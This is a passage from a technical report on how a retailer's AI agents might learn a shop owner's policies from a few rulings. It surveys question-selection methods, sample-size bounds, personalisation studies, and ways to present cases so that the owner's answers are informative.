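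The regret rule suits the retailer best, because a ruling is useful only if the agents act differently afterwards. It requires estimates of how often each kind of decision comes up and how serious a mistake would be, but rough estimates are enough when the scores differ by a factor of ten. Information gain is a sensible fallback when nobody can estimate how serious mistakes would be, or when a ruling might guide decisions that haven't come up yet. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes a method that is practical in the same way as the regret rule, since it looks for the items a user likes most without learning how the user feels about all the others.

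### Letting a language model ask the questions

Early work with language models used no scores and just told the model to ask something informative. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), 388 people spent up to five minutes explaining which online articles they prefer, what makes an email address valid, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some wrote a description, while others answered GPT-4's questions or judged cases it invented. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

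Yes-or-no questions gave better predictions than people's own descriptions in all three domains, though the difference in the loaf of bread domain may have been chance. When open-ended questions and invented cases are also counted, GPT-4's questioning did better than the descriptions in six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on the measure. Descriptions of email addresses gave slightly worse predictions than no information. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

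Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, used a separate statistical model to choose the questions. GPT-4 first listed ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. The statistical model tracked how much the reader seemed to care about each feature and chose the comparison with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then turned that comparison into an ordinary question with example articles.

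About 40 people tried each version of the system. The statistical model predicted their choices between New York Times articles better when it, rather than GPT-4, chose the comparisons. Participants ranked the ten features by importance, but their rankings predicted their choices poorly. Similarly, the shop's owner might rank loyalty above profit and still refuse most loyal customers who ask for an exception.

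### Scoring questions with candidates written by a model

Handa and colleagues' method can't learn about a feature missing from GPT-4's list. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) have a language model write whole candidates in ordinary language, discard any that contradict earlier answers, and treat the rest as equally likely. The model also proposes questions, and the system asks the one with the highest information gain, estimated from the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers.

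The test used the game of 20 Questions, in which a player has to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing. The table shows how often GPT-4o succeeded with different ways of choosing the question.

| How GPT-4o chose | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whatever it liked | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Judged for itself which proposed question was best | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Most even split of the candidates | 83% | 63% | 40% |
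| Highest information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Highest information gain, with unchecked candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Calculating the scores worked clearly better than asking the model to judge the same questions. Checking the candidates mattered even more. Without the check, GPT-4o kept animals that earlier answers had ruled out among its candidates, and for animals and things it did worse than with no method at all. The retailer's selector should therefore test every candidate against the owner's past rulings before using it.

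The gains were smaller on a task closer to the retailer's. The system asked five multiple-choice questions about a user's taste in films, then recommended ten films. Choosing questions by information gain led to better-rated recommendations than letting the model choose its own, most clearly when a different kind of model gave the answers. Picking the question with the least predictable answer brought no improvement. Language models simulated the users in both tests, so the benefit to real people is unknown.

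### Gains over random choice

Unlike Choudhury and colleagues, Wang and colleagues compared their method with choosing questions at random. They trained a small language model on past answers to political surveys, school mathematics questions and 20 Questions. For each new person or object, the model chose from 20 questions and then predicted the answers to five others. Choosing by information gain gave more accurate predictions than choosing at random on all three datasets, and planning several questions ahead improved accuracy further.

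The benefit was largest for unusual answers, those that fewer than 30% of people would give. For these, the percentage gain over random choice was about five times the gain for all answers in the political surveys, and more than ten times in the other two datasets. This is encouraging for the retailer, whose agents can already guess how a typical shop owner would decide and need to learn where this owner differs.

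However, when Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to a model without the special training, accuracy on unusual answers in 20 Questions fell almost 15% below the accuracy with random choice. A selector whose candidates predict badly will pick the wrong cases. The retailer has only one owner and can't train on thousands of similar people, so it should compare the selector's choices with random ones before trusting them.

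Other comparisons with random choice have had mixed results. In exploratory tests with simulated people, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between choosing articles at random, choosing them for variety and choosing them for uncertainty. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, compared ways of choosing tasks for ranking game-playing agents. Classical Elo ratings, whose basic version uses randomly chosen tasks, were consistently reliable.

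A more favourable result comes from Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*. They wanted to find the best of many language models for a task while paying people to label as few examples as possible. Starting from information gain, they derive a rule that works even when answers are whole sentences:

- pick the case with the lowest sum, over all pairs of candidates, of probability of one × probability of the other × similarity of their answers

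The rule favours cases where the most plausible candidates give very different answers. In tests, it found the best language model with up to 81.8% fewer labelled examples than the strongest alternative, and it beat all the alternatives, including random choice, on all 23 datasets. The retailer could use this rule when the owner's ruling is likely to be something like "pay, but charge for the return label". But the best model was always among the candidates in these tests, and the owner's intent may not be.

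### Inventing the most informative case

Sometimes the candidates differ only in situations that the record doesn't contain. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a runaway train from several people towards one. If one track is nearly always empty, a driver who counts lives and a driver who refuses to cause harm will behave identically. The only way to tell them apart is to ask what each would do with people on both tracks.

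Their system invents such cases for agents that steer through a simple map or drive in a video game. It generates four kinds of behaviour and asks a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral:

- behaviour on which several versions of the learned preferences disagree
- behaviour that the system expects the user to like most
- behaviour that it expects the user to like least
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled

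In the map task, the system learned to recognise every unsafe state and its agent never entered one, while agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. The users were simulated, and the safety rules were much simpler than a shop owner's wishes.

Asking about the behaviour the system rates highest is particularly useful for the retailer. If all the candidates share a mistake, they won't disagree about it, so none of the three scoring rules will pick a case that reveals it. The selector could instead have the marketing agents write the email they are most confident the owner would love. If the owner hates it, that reveals a mistake none of the agents suspected.

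Invented cases also have to be realistic. Reddy and colleagues add a term to each score to reward behaviour that is likely to occur. The system may produce scenes that users can't understand if this term has no weight, but it produces nothing interesting if the term has too much.

### Cases that are too hard to answer

Cases that divide the candidates evenly are often hard for the owner to decide. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its user wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres a second. Under the removal rule, the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would eliminate half the possible speeds, but hardly anyone could tell the two apart. The paper also proves that a question with two identical options gets the highest score the removal rule can give.

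Information gain avoids this by subtracting the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the selector knew the user's preferences. In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, asking whether a mystery celebrity is European scores 0.80 bits because the answer is hard to predict but definite. Asking whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal is about equally unpredictable but scores only 0.01 bits, because the player would have to guess the answer even if they knew who the celebrity was. Bıyık and colleagues report that users found questions chosen by information gain easier and that the robot learned faster from them.

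This works only if the selector can predict when the owner will hesitate. The candidate "pay until day 60" implies that the owner would be as sure about day 59 as about day 20, but the predictions should be less certain near each cut-off. Bıyık and colleagues also let users answer that two options are about equal, which would help the retailer too. If the owner doesn't care whether the limit is day 44 or day 45, the agents can pick either. Bıyık and colleagues' method stops when no question is worth asking, as does the value-of-information rule for clarifying questions.

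### Noisy and changing answers

Even careful people sometimes judge the same case differently at different times. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer et al., 2024) cites an experiment in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. On some repeated cases, they departed from their usual choice 10% to 18% of the time, apparently more often when they found the case difficult.

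Such errors are serious for a selector that deletes candidates. Six well-chosen cases can find an exact cut-off between day 31 and day 90, but if each ruling has a 10% chance of being wrong, all six will be right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The real chance is probably lower, because the last few cases are close to the cut-off, where errors are more likely. If the selector uses Bayes' rule instead, a wrong ruling lowers the true policy's probability without eliminating it, and later rulings can restore it.

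Keswani and colleagues simulated people who made as many as 50 comparisons and tested two kinds of noise. When people had stable priorities but sometimes made mistakes in applying them, Bayesian selection still learned faster than random selection. When the priorities themselves varied between comparisons, Bayesian selection did no better than random selection at almost every level of noise.

Bayesian selection also had trouble when the simulated people permanently switched to entirely new priorities partway through the test. It overtook random choice within about 20 more comparisons when the cases had five features, but with ten features it did the same as random choice or worse for the rest of the test. The selector had chosen its questions and set its probabilities from answers that no longer applied. An owner who is still forming a view on retention discounts could cause the same problem,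 so early rulings on an unfamiliar subject should count for less than later ones.

### When no candidate is right

The owner's true policy may also be missing from the list. The four refund policies differ only in their deadlines, but the owner might care about who caused the delay. They would refund one pair of boots on day 33 because a courier held it up, and refuse another on day 33 because the customer forgot to post it. A selector that considers only deadlines would treat one of these rulings as a mistake and keep selecting cases to test different days.

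Keswani and colleagues also tested this. Their two selection methods modeled people as adding up weighted features, but some of the simulated people followed if–then rules. With few features, both methods did about the same as random choice or worse, and with many features the better one was only slightly ahead. Selection also lost most of its advantage when people relied on several features that weren't available to the selector. Shop owners probably use many if–then rules, such as never refunding worn boots, so the candidates should include them.

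One safeguard is to add a candidate called "none of these", which gives payment and refusal an equal chance in every case. Suppose it starts out as likely as the best policy on the list, which gives each of its predictions a 90% chance of being right. If that policy gets 6 of 20 rulings wrong, "none of these" becomes about four times as likely as the policy (0.5²⁰ compared with 0.9¹⁴ × 0.1⁶). The agents can't use "none of these" to decide what to do, but its rise is a signal to write new candidates. The owner's reasons are a good place to start, since "it was the courier's fault" suggests a policy that no list of deadlines would contain.

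### Odd cases and a check on the selector

Cases that none of the candidates can predict tend to be strange. A return might have no delivery date, a message in two languages and a refund to a closed account. The candidates could easily disagree about it, but only because none of them was written with such a case in mind. A ruling on it would affect almost no other decisions. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier work in which outliers kept active selection from outperforming random choice. The regret rule mostly avoids these cases because it counts how many later decisions each ruling would affect. A selector that uses information gain could multiply each score by how often similar decisions come up.

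The ten cases a day that the owner sees at random can help test the selector, because it didn't choose them. Before the owner rules on each one, the selector should record what its leading candidates predict. Few of these cases will be late returns, so the test has to cover all the types of decision that the selector works on. For a fair comparison, the retailer could choose cases by information gain or regret for half of those types and at random for the other half. If the predictions improve just as fast for the types with random cases, the selector's choices are no more useful than random ones.

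## How few cases are enough

Even a perfect selector has to show the owner some minimum number of cases, because each yes-or-no ruling provides at most one bit of information.

### The lower limit

A ruling can at best remove half of the remaining candidates. If there are 1,000 candidate versions of the owner's intent, one ruling leaves 500, two leave 250, and ten leave a single one, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general,

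- fewest rulings = log₂(number of candidates), rounded up

If each ruling has two possible answers, a million candidates would take only 20 rulings, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Allowing more answers lowers that minimum. If the owner can pay, refuse or refund half, seven rulings could be enough for 1,000 candidates, because 3⁷ is 2,187.

Mistakes in the owner's rulings raise the minimum number of cases needed. Suppose that a random 10% of the rulings are the opposite of what the owner would normally decide. Even a selector that knew the owner's policy would be unsure of each ruling, with an entropy of 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or 0.47 bits. A yes-or-no ruling has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so it can carry at most 0.53 bits about the policy. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely candidate policies takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, so the owner has to make at least 19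 rulings (9.97 / 0.53 = 18.8).

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes a procedure that comes close to this limit when the candidates form a long ordered list, such as possible cut-off days. The limit is an average, and it is slightly lower if some chance of choosing the wrong candidate is acceptable. Accepting a 10% chance would reduce 19 to about 17, by the bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023).

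By the same calculation, a careful owner who wrongly approves 20% of the decisions they would want to refuse, and makes no other mistakes, needs at least 17 rulings. An owner who spends six seconds on each case and wrongly approves 93% of such decisions needs at least 263. If the careful owner spends a minute on each case, their 17 rulings take 17 minutes, while the hurried owner's 263 take about 26.

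All these figures assume that the owner's policy is among the candidates and existed before the first question, rather than taking shape as the owner answered.

### Chosen cases against random ones

Suppose the owner would refund late returns up to some cut-off between day 31 and day 130. Seven chosen cases can find the exact day, because seven yes-or-no rulings can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities and there are only 100 possible days. If 10% of the rulings were wrong, it would take at least 13 cases.

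With random cases, the selector has to wait for returns that happen to fall just below and just above the cut-off. If late returns are spread evenly over the range, n cases have a 0.99ⁿ chance of all missing the 1% just below the cut-off, and the same chance of all missing the 1% just above. Getting a case in both places with 95% confidence takes about 370 cases, which would fill the owner's whole budget for 12 days.

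The advantage of choosing cases over drawing them at random grows as the owner asks for more precision. Dasgupta notes in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that the number of chosen cases grows with the logarithm of 1/error, while the number of random ones grows with 1/error itself. Locating the cut-off to within 0.1% instead of 1% takes three more chosen cases, or ten times as many random ones.

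The number of cases needed therefore grows slowly with precision but in proportion to the number of separate policies. If the shop has 50 unrelated cut-offs, such as the largest goodwill discount and the longest acceptable delivery time, finding each to within 1% takes 350 chosen cases in total. Finding them all ten times more precisely would take 500, while having ten times as many cut-offs would take 3,500.

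The number also grows when one judgment depends on several features at once. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study how many questions of the form "which of these two do you prefer?" it takes to rank a set of options. They assume that each option has a known position on a few features, and that people prefer options closer to their ideal combination. With n options and d features, the number of possible rankings then grows like n²ᵈ, far more slowly than the number of all orderings. For 100 suppliers, their formula gives these limits:

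| What the owner's ranking depends on | Fewest comparisons that could settle it |
|---|---|
| One known feature, such as price | 13 |
| Two known features | 24 |
| Five known features | 55 |
| No known features | 525 |

Jamieson and Nowak's procedure uses only pairs whose order can't be deduced from earlier answers. For n options with d features, it needs a number of questions proportional to d × log n on average, though some arrangements of 100 suppliers could require at least 99. If the pairs were chosen at random, even a 50% chance of settling the ranking of 100 suppliers with two features would take at least 3,500 of the 4,950 possible comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak compare the task to an eye test, in which a doctor finds one prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times. The doctor can do this because the relevant features of a lens are already known, but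 the retailer would have to find out which features of a supplier matter to the owner.

### When choosing hardly helps

Suppose one of the shop's 100 brands may come from a supplier that gives no credit for returned stock, and the owner would refuse late returns of that brand only. Each ruling on a late return settles the question for only one brand. Finding the exception takes about 50 rulings on average, and confirming that there isn't one takes 100. Dasgupta proves that no way of choosing cases avoids this when each possible exception changes the usual rule for a separate group of cases.

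Larger exceptions are easier to find. If the owner would refuse returns within some band of prices, and the band covers 10% of returns, the selector will hit it after about ten random cases and can then find both edges by repeated halving. A band that covers 1% takes about 100 cases to hit. Exceptions that follow no pattern are the hardest to find. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* shows that if a rule singles out a fixed number of cases from a list, and any combination is equally likely, finding them takes on average at least one ruling for every eight cases on the list. If the owner wants five friends among 1,000 customers treated generously, the agents would need an average of at least 125 rulings to identify them, so asking the owner for their names is much easier.

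Unusual cases can sometimes restore fast halving. Dasgupta gives a geometric example in which a small amount of different data does this, though the selector may have to search an enormous pool to find it. The retailer could invent such a case for the 100 brands, such as a parcel from a wholesale customer containing boots of 50 brands. If the owner would refund everything, the exception must be among the other 50, and about seven such parcels would find it. The agents could also ask whether the owner would treat any brand differently, but that works only if the owner thinks of the exception without seeing it.

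### Cases picked by somebody who knows the rule

A teacher who already knows the rule can do better than any selector. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) measures how hard a rule is to teach by its teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples that excludes every other possible rule. The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the number of examples needed for the rule that is hardest to teach.

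A cut-off has a teaching dimension of two, meaning that two is the fewest examples that can teach it. If the owner pays on day 45 and refuses on day 46, those two decisions show exactly where the cut-off is, and a finer scale would still need only two. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of finding a cut-off to within 0.1%, which take about 1,000 random examples, 10 chosen by the learner or 2 chosen by a teacher.

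Rules with several conditions need a few more examples. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives a teaching dimension of r + 2 for rules that require r conditions at once, up to one more than the number of features. Suppose the agents record 20 yes-or-no features of each late return, and the owner pays only if the boots are unworn, the courier caused the delay and the customer has an account. Two refunds that have only those three features in common show that the other 17 don't matter. Three refusals, each missing only one condition and a different one each time, show that all three do. So five examples are enough. There are 3²⁰ such rules, so a selector that starts with all of them equally likely would need at least 32 rulings.

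Agents can't match these numbers, because they would have to know the cut-off to choose days 45 and 46, or know which three features matter to choose the five returns. Even the owner, as teacher, would have to go through all 100 brands to show by examples alone that none is an exception.

The owner could act as the teacher, but people don't naturally teach this way. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu watched people teach a robot a simple cut-off and found three strategies. Zhu (2012) reports in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* that none of the teachers started at the boundary. Zhu, Singla and colleagues suggest that the learner can prompt the teacher, since it knows what a good pair of examples looks like even without knowing the cut-off. The retailer's agents could ask the owner for the latest return they would accept and the earliest they would refuse.

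A teacher also has to know how the learner generalises. If the boots on day 45 are brown and those on day 46 are black, an agent might conclude that the owner dislikes black boots. The two cases should therefore be identical except for the date.

### What studies of personalisation have measured

Several recent studies measured how quickly a system learns one person's preferences. They tested opinions and tastes rather than business decisions, but they show how much a system can learn from a handful of answers.

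*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) used many users' choices to learn a small set of scoring functions for qualities such as formality and length, then estimated only how much weight to give each function for each new user. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) predicted how 848 real people had answered the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and trust. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked simulated users how they like things explained. *P-GenRM* (2026) predicted which chatbot answers a user would prefer.

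| Task | Data from other people | Result | Where it flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers that simulated users prefer | 100 choices from each earlier user | Beat ordinary answers 77% of the time after 5 choices, 83% after 10, 85% after 20 | About 10 |
| Predicting survey answers | About 130 answers from each of 3,956 people | 44% of the possible gain after 1 question, 70% after 2, 94% after 8 | About 8 of 131 |
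| Explaining things as simulated users like | 50 full profiles for each of 80 problems per subject | 72–82% of the best possible score before any questions, 77–87% after 5 | Rose slowly throughout |
| Predicting preferred chatbot answers | A few choices from each training user | 60% correct after 1 choice, 65% after 2, 73% after 3 or 4 | 3 |

These numbers are small, but some of the gains are small too. In Xu and colleagues' study, the possible gain from using a person's whole questionnaire appears to have been only about three percentage points of accuracy, because a lead of 1.65 points over a rival method was about half of that gain. In Bose and colleagues' study, a system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences came within four to six points of the one that asked five questions.

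The best evidence from real people about which answers they prefer comes from a test by Shenfeld and colleagues with 28 volunteers. After making 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). In a separate test, largely with simulated judgments, answers based on five choices won 77% of the time, and answers based on instructions that users had written themselves won 62% of the time.

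Choosing the questions well helped much more in one study than in the other. Shenfeld and colleagues needed 15 chosen comparisons to match more than 40 random ones. For Bose and colleagues, five chosen questions did only as well as six random ones, and most of their improvement came from what they already knew about how preferences go together.

A curve can flatten while there is still more to learn. Xu and colleagues also tried a standard method from educational testing, which places each person on a single scale. On the World Values Survey, it never got much beyond 40% of the possible gain, because one scale can't describe a person's views on religion, immigration and science. Shenfeld and colleagues found that using more than six scoring functions helped little, but they had a fixed 40 answers per user, and a more detailed description needs more answers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences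 with Reward Features* (2025) reports that adapting to a new user took a few dozen ranked pairs.

### Answers borrowed from other people

Three or ten answers can be enough only because the system already has data from earlier users on what people who give those answers tend to want. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a simple version that represents a new user as a set of weights on earlier users. Each answer raises the weight of the earlier users who would have given it. In one of its tests, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains on 100 or 150 labelled pairs from each earlier user.

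Without other people's data, a system needs many more answers. Shenfeld and colleagues needed about 25 times as many when they trained a separate model for each user. At that rate, ten answers would become 250, or more than eight days of the owner's budget. When Bose and colleagues removed what their system had learned about how preferences go together, its results stayed close to those for an average user and improved only slowly with more questions.

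The retailer has no survey of 4,000 shop owners, but its agents run on language models trained on what many people have written about running shops. This helps an owner who resembles those people but hinders one who doesn't. Suppose the selector starts by giving a common returns policy a probability of 99% and this owner's actual policy 0.1%. If 10% of rulings are mistakes, each correct ruling on a case where the two policies differ multiplies the odds in favour of the owner's policy by nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). The owner's policy needs four such rulings to overtake the common one, whereas it would need only one if the two had started level. If the selector gives the owner's policy no probability at all, it will never find that policy, however many rulings it gets.

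Preferences that the system infers without asking are a bigger risk. Bose and colleagues' system fills in a user's whole profile from five answers, and they warn against relying on the inferred parts when a user's real needs differ. Shops that accept late returns may also tend to offer generous discounts. If the agents inferred one from the other, a few rulings on boot returns would lead them to cut prices for an owner who takes back almost anything but never discounts. They would also have no reason to ask about discounts, because they would already have inferred an answer.

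Personalisation can also reduce accuracy on questions where a person holds the majority view. On a second survey, Xu and colleagues' system became 3.7 percentage points less accurate on such questions, although it improved overall. They suggest checking how well someone's answers fit the usual patterns and asking more questions if the fit is poor. Likewise, if the owner's first few rulings differ from what the selector predicted, the retailer should plan for many more cases and confirm each inferred policy with at least one real decision before the agents rely on it.

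### When to stop

The retailer can stop asking about a decision type when the remaining disagreement between candidates no longer changes what the agents do, or changes it too rarely to matter. If the only open question is whether the cut-off is day 44 or day 45, and one return a month arrives on day 45, a ruling is worth at most $5 a month. A ruling on the hospital orders was worth $55 a day, so the agents should show the retailer those orders instead.

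Dasgupta points out that stopping because the remaining candidates largely agree is justified only if the candidates' initial probabilities were right.

Xu and colleagues' system stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score. It stopped after about eight questions on both surveys, with 94% of the possible gain on the World Values Survey but only 62.5% on the second. The single-scale method stops once it has measured the person's position on its scale precisely enough. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about seven questions with 31% of the gain, so it missed most of what lay outside that scale.

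The retailer therefore also needs a test that doesn't rely on the selector's estimate of its own knowledge. It can use the predictions recorded for the owner's random cases. By the rule of three, 60 correct predictions in a row suggest that the agents would disagree with the owner on fewer than 5% of such decisions. Testing needs far more cases than learning, which may need only seven to find a cut-off. But the owner already sees ten random cases a day, so collecting 60 predictions across the whole hierarchy takes six days. Decisions with serious consequences, such as contract changes, need a separate test because few of them will appear among those 60.

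The retailer should set the number of test cases in advance, because agents that are right only 90% of the time will eventually get 20 predictions in a row right if testing continues.

The target also has to allow for the owner's mistakes. If 10% of rulings are wrong at random, agents that applied the policy perfectly would match only 90% of them, and would almost never match 60 in a row. The owner would match their own earlier rulings even less often, 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), because either ruling could be wrong. So if the owner agrees with themselves on about 82% of repeated cases, and the agents correctly predict about 90% of new rulings, more cases are unlikely to help.

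### What restarts the count

When a new type of decision appears, the selector has no rulings from the owner on that type, but it keeps the rulings it has on other types. A change in the business may also reopen a settled type. For example, if the courier starts charging $15 for each return, the selector should show the owner one case on each side of the old cut-off. If the owner rules the same way as before on both, the old policy can probably stand.

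When the owner contradicts an earlier ruling, the contradiction may be a slip, so the selector should show a similar case before discarding anything. If the owner confirms the change, the earlier rulings on that subject no longer count, and the selector starts learning that subject again.

The owner's rulings still apply after the agents switch to a new language model. The new model can first predict the recorded rulings without seeing them, which takes none of the owner's time. The test on fresh random cases then has to start again, because the new model may make different mistakes on decisions unlike any in the record.

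If the business gets a new owner, the old owner's rulings become data from another person. They are a better starting point than the habits of thousands of strangers, but the new owner should still rule on fresh cases for every policy that matters.

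## Presenting a case and its tradeoffs

The agents can learn from a ruling only if they know what the owner was choosing between. Suppose a customer returns an unworn $64 pair of boots on day 41. The policy allows 30 days, but she has ordered from the shop for six years. A customer-service agent could write to the owner: "A loyal customer wants to return some boots slightly late. We recommend a refund as a gesture of goodwill. Approve?"

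The owner will probably say yes, but the agents will learn very little from it. A yes could mean that the owner is willing to pay anyone on day 41, is willing to pay long-standing customers on any day, or went along with the recommendation. A no would be just as hard to interpret, because an owner who wanted to offer an exchange had no way to say so.

### What a case should contain

A better version of the same case has six parts:

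| Part | What the owner sees |
|---|---|
| Situation | Boots costing $64 came back unworn on day 41, under a 30-day policy. The customer says she was travelling. In six years she has placed 36 orders and returned three, all on time. |
| Options | Full refund, refund less $10, exchange, or refusal |
| Who gains and loses | A full refund costs the shop about $10 after it resells the boots. A refusal leaves the customer with boots she doesn't want. A refund may seem unfair to customers who met the deadline. |
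| Uncertainty | A refusal might lose her future orders. The agents put the chance at 10% to 30%, based on few past cases. |
| Reach | The ruling would govern about six similar returns a day, which would cost about $22,000 a year to refund. |
| What the agents would do unasked | Pay the full refund (the owner sees this only after answering) |

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes similar contents for an AI-written decision brief, including the people affected, the main uncertainties and several ways of framing the tradeoff. The reader could expand any part for more detail. The proposal is untested, but some evidence suggests that explaining tradeoffs helps. In *Comparative Explanations* (2025), people who read an explanation of how two options differed made choices that scored 1.83 on average, the same as an ideal chooser, compared with 1.69 for people without explanations.

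The list of options needs particular care. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) reports that in a few scenarios, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often analysed the question as posed when they should have suggested other options. An agent that isn't told to look for other options may therefore offer only "refund or refuse".

The longer version might take the owner two minutes to read, which is $5 of their time. That is worth spending on a ruling that governs six returns a day, but a shorter version is enough for a one-off return.

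### What the agents learn from each kind of answer

The owner could approve or reject a decision, choose between options, rank them, or write a ruling with reasons. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of answer for teaching a program which words have positive connotations. The study timed real people giving answers, and used simulated answers based on human ratings to estimate how many the program needed to reach 75% accuracy. The last column multiplies the time per answer by the number of answers needed.

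| Answer | Most it can convey | Time each | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 3 bits | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where positive ends | 6.9 bits | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed 85% fewer answers than labelling but reduced the time by only about 40%. The saving would probably be smaller for the retailer, because people read a word almost instantly, while four unrelated cases could take the owner four minutes or more to read. Ranking makes more sense for four options in one case, or for four versions of a return that differ in one detail.

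A choice between two cases has a different weakness. If the owner would rather refund the loyal customer than a new customer on day 35, the agents still don't know whether to refund either. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that comparisons give only relative information, while a thumbs-up can mean different things from different people. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds that when a fine ordering matters, not knowing each person's threshold makes ratings much less efficient than comparisons. The retailer has one owner, so the agents have only one threshold to learn, though it may change. Goldberger and Rudi use ratings first to get a rough picture, then comparisons to separate the close contenders. The retailer could likewise use approvals and rejections to find roughly where the owner draws the line, then comparisons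 to refine it.

The format of a question can also change the answer. Gamblers in Slovic's research often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Similarly, an owner who refuses to give a customer a refund might still name a large sum they would spend to keep that customer. The agents should record which question the owner answered.

None of these formats reveals the owner's reasons. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student likes small classes, but under a standard statistical model it is equally plausible that the student prefers names early in the alphabet. Written reasons help, but they take time. For *DesignPref* (2025), 13 designers each spent about three hours explaining 106 choices between closely matched designs, or about 100 seconds per reason. At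 that rate, explaining 30 rulings would add 50 minutes to the owner's half hour.

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a method that takes less effort. After each choice, their system displays in plain words what it would infer, and the person confirms, removes or changes each statement. They tested it on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. The corrections helped predict people's other choices, and people preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes.

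Suppose the owner gives the loyal customer a full refund. The agents then show two variants, one in which a first-time customer makes the same return and one in which the loyal customer makes it on day 75. The owner refuses both. The agents propose a rule that refunds "customers of several years' standing" up to some day between 41 and 75. The owner changes the phrase to "customers who order often and rarely return anything". Without that correction, the agents would also have refunded a six-year customer who sends back half of what she buys.

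| Ruling | What the agents can infer from the poor version | What they can infer from the good version |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund | The owner accepts this refund, for unknown reasons | The owner pays on day 41 for frequent customers who rarely return anything, knowing the yearly cost, but not on day 75 |
| Refusal | The owner objects to something about a full refund | The deadline matters more than this customer's record, even when a refund costs only $10 |
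| Refund less $10 | The owner can't give this ruling | The owner wants to keep the customer but doesn't want the shop to pay for the delay |

### The same case on a different day

The owner might still decide differently next week. The earlier figure of 10% to 18% for changed answers comes from the kidney experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered.

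The analysis of the larger experiment covered 52 people. On the three pairs where nearly everybody agreed, participants chose their usual patient about 99% of the time. On the three that divided people, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give different answers on two given days about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

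People don't seem to have changed their answers out of haste. On one divisive pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 when they didn't. They could go back before confirming a choice, but did so less than 2% of the time. Answers were least stable when the two patients were nearly equal according to the person's own apparent priorities. This is somewhat reassuring, because choosing the wrong option does little harm if the two are nearly equal by the owner's standards. The agents should treat a changed ruling as a sign that the case is close to the owner's cut-off.

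### Order, defaults and recommendations

People give extra weight to a number they see first. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated a quantity after seeing a misleading number either before or after the background information. On average, their estimates were 51% of the way from that number to the truth when they saw the number first, and 68% when they saw it last. The paper reports an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, though its averages and spreads imply about 0.8. So a line such as "we usually refund $64" should come after the facts of the return, if it appears at all.

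Defaults can have a much larger effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community conversations by theme. Without suggestions, a majority of the five people who read each quotation applied 40% of GPT-4's labels. When people saw GPT-4's labels, that rose to between 81% and 87%. All five applied 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, and 38% when the labels were preselected. The suggestions saved no time, but people felt more confident.

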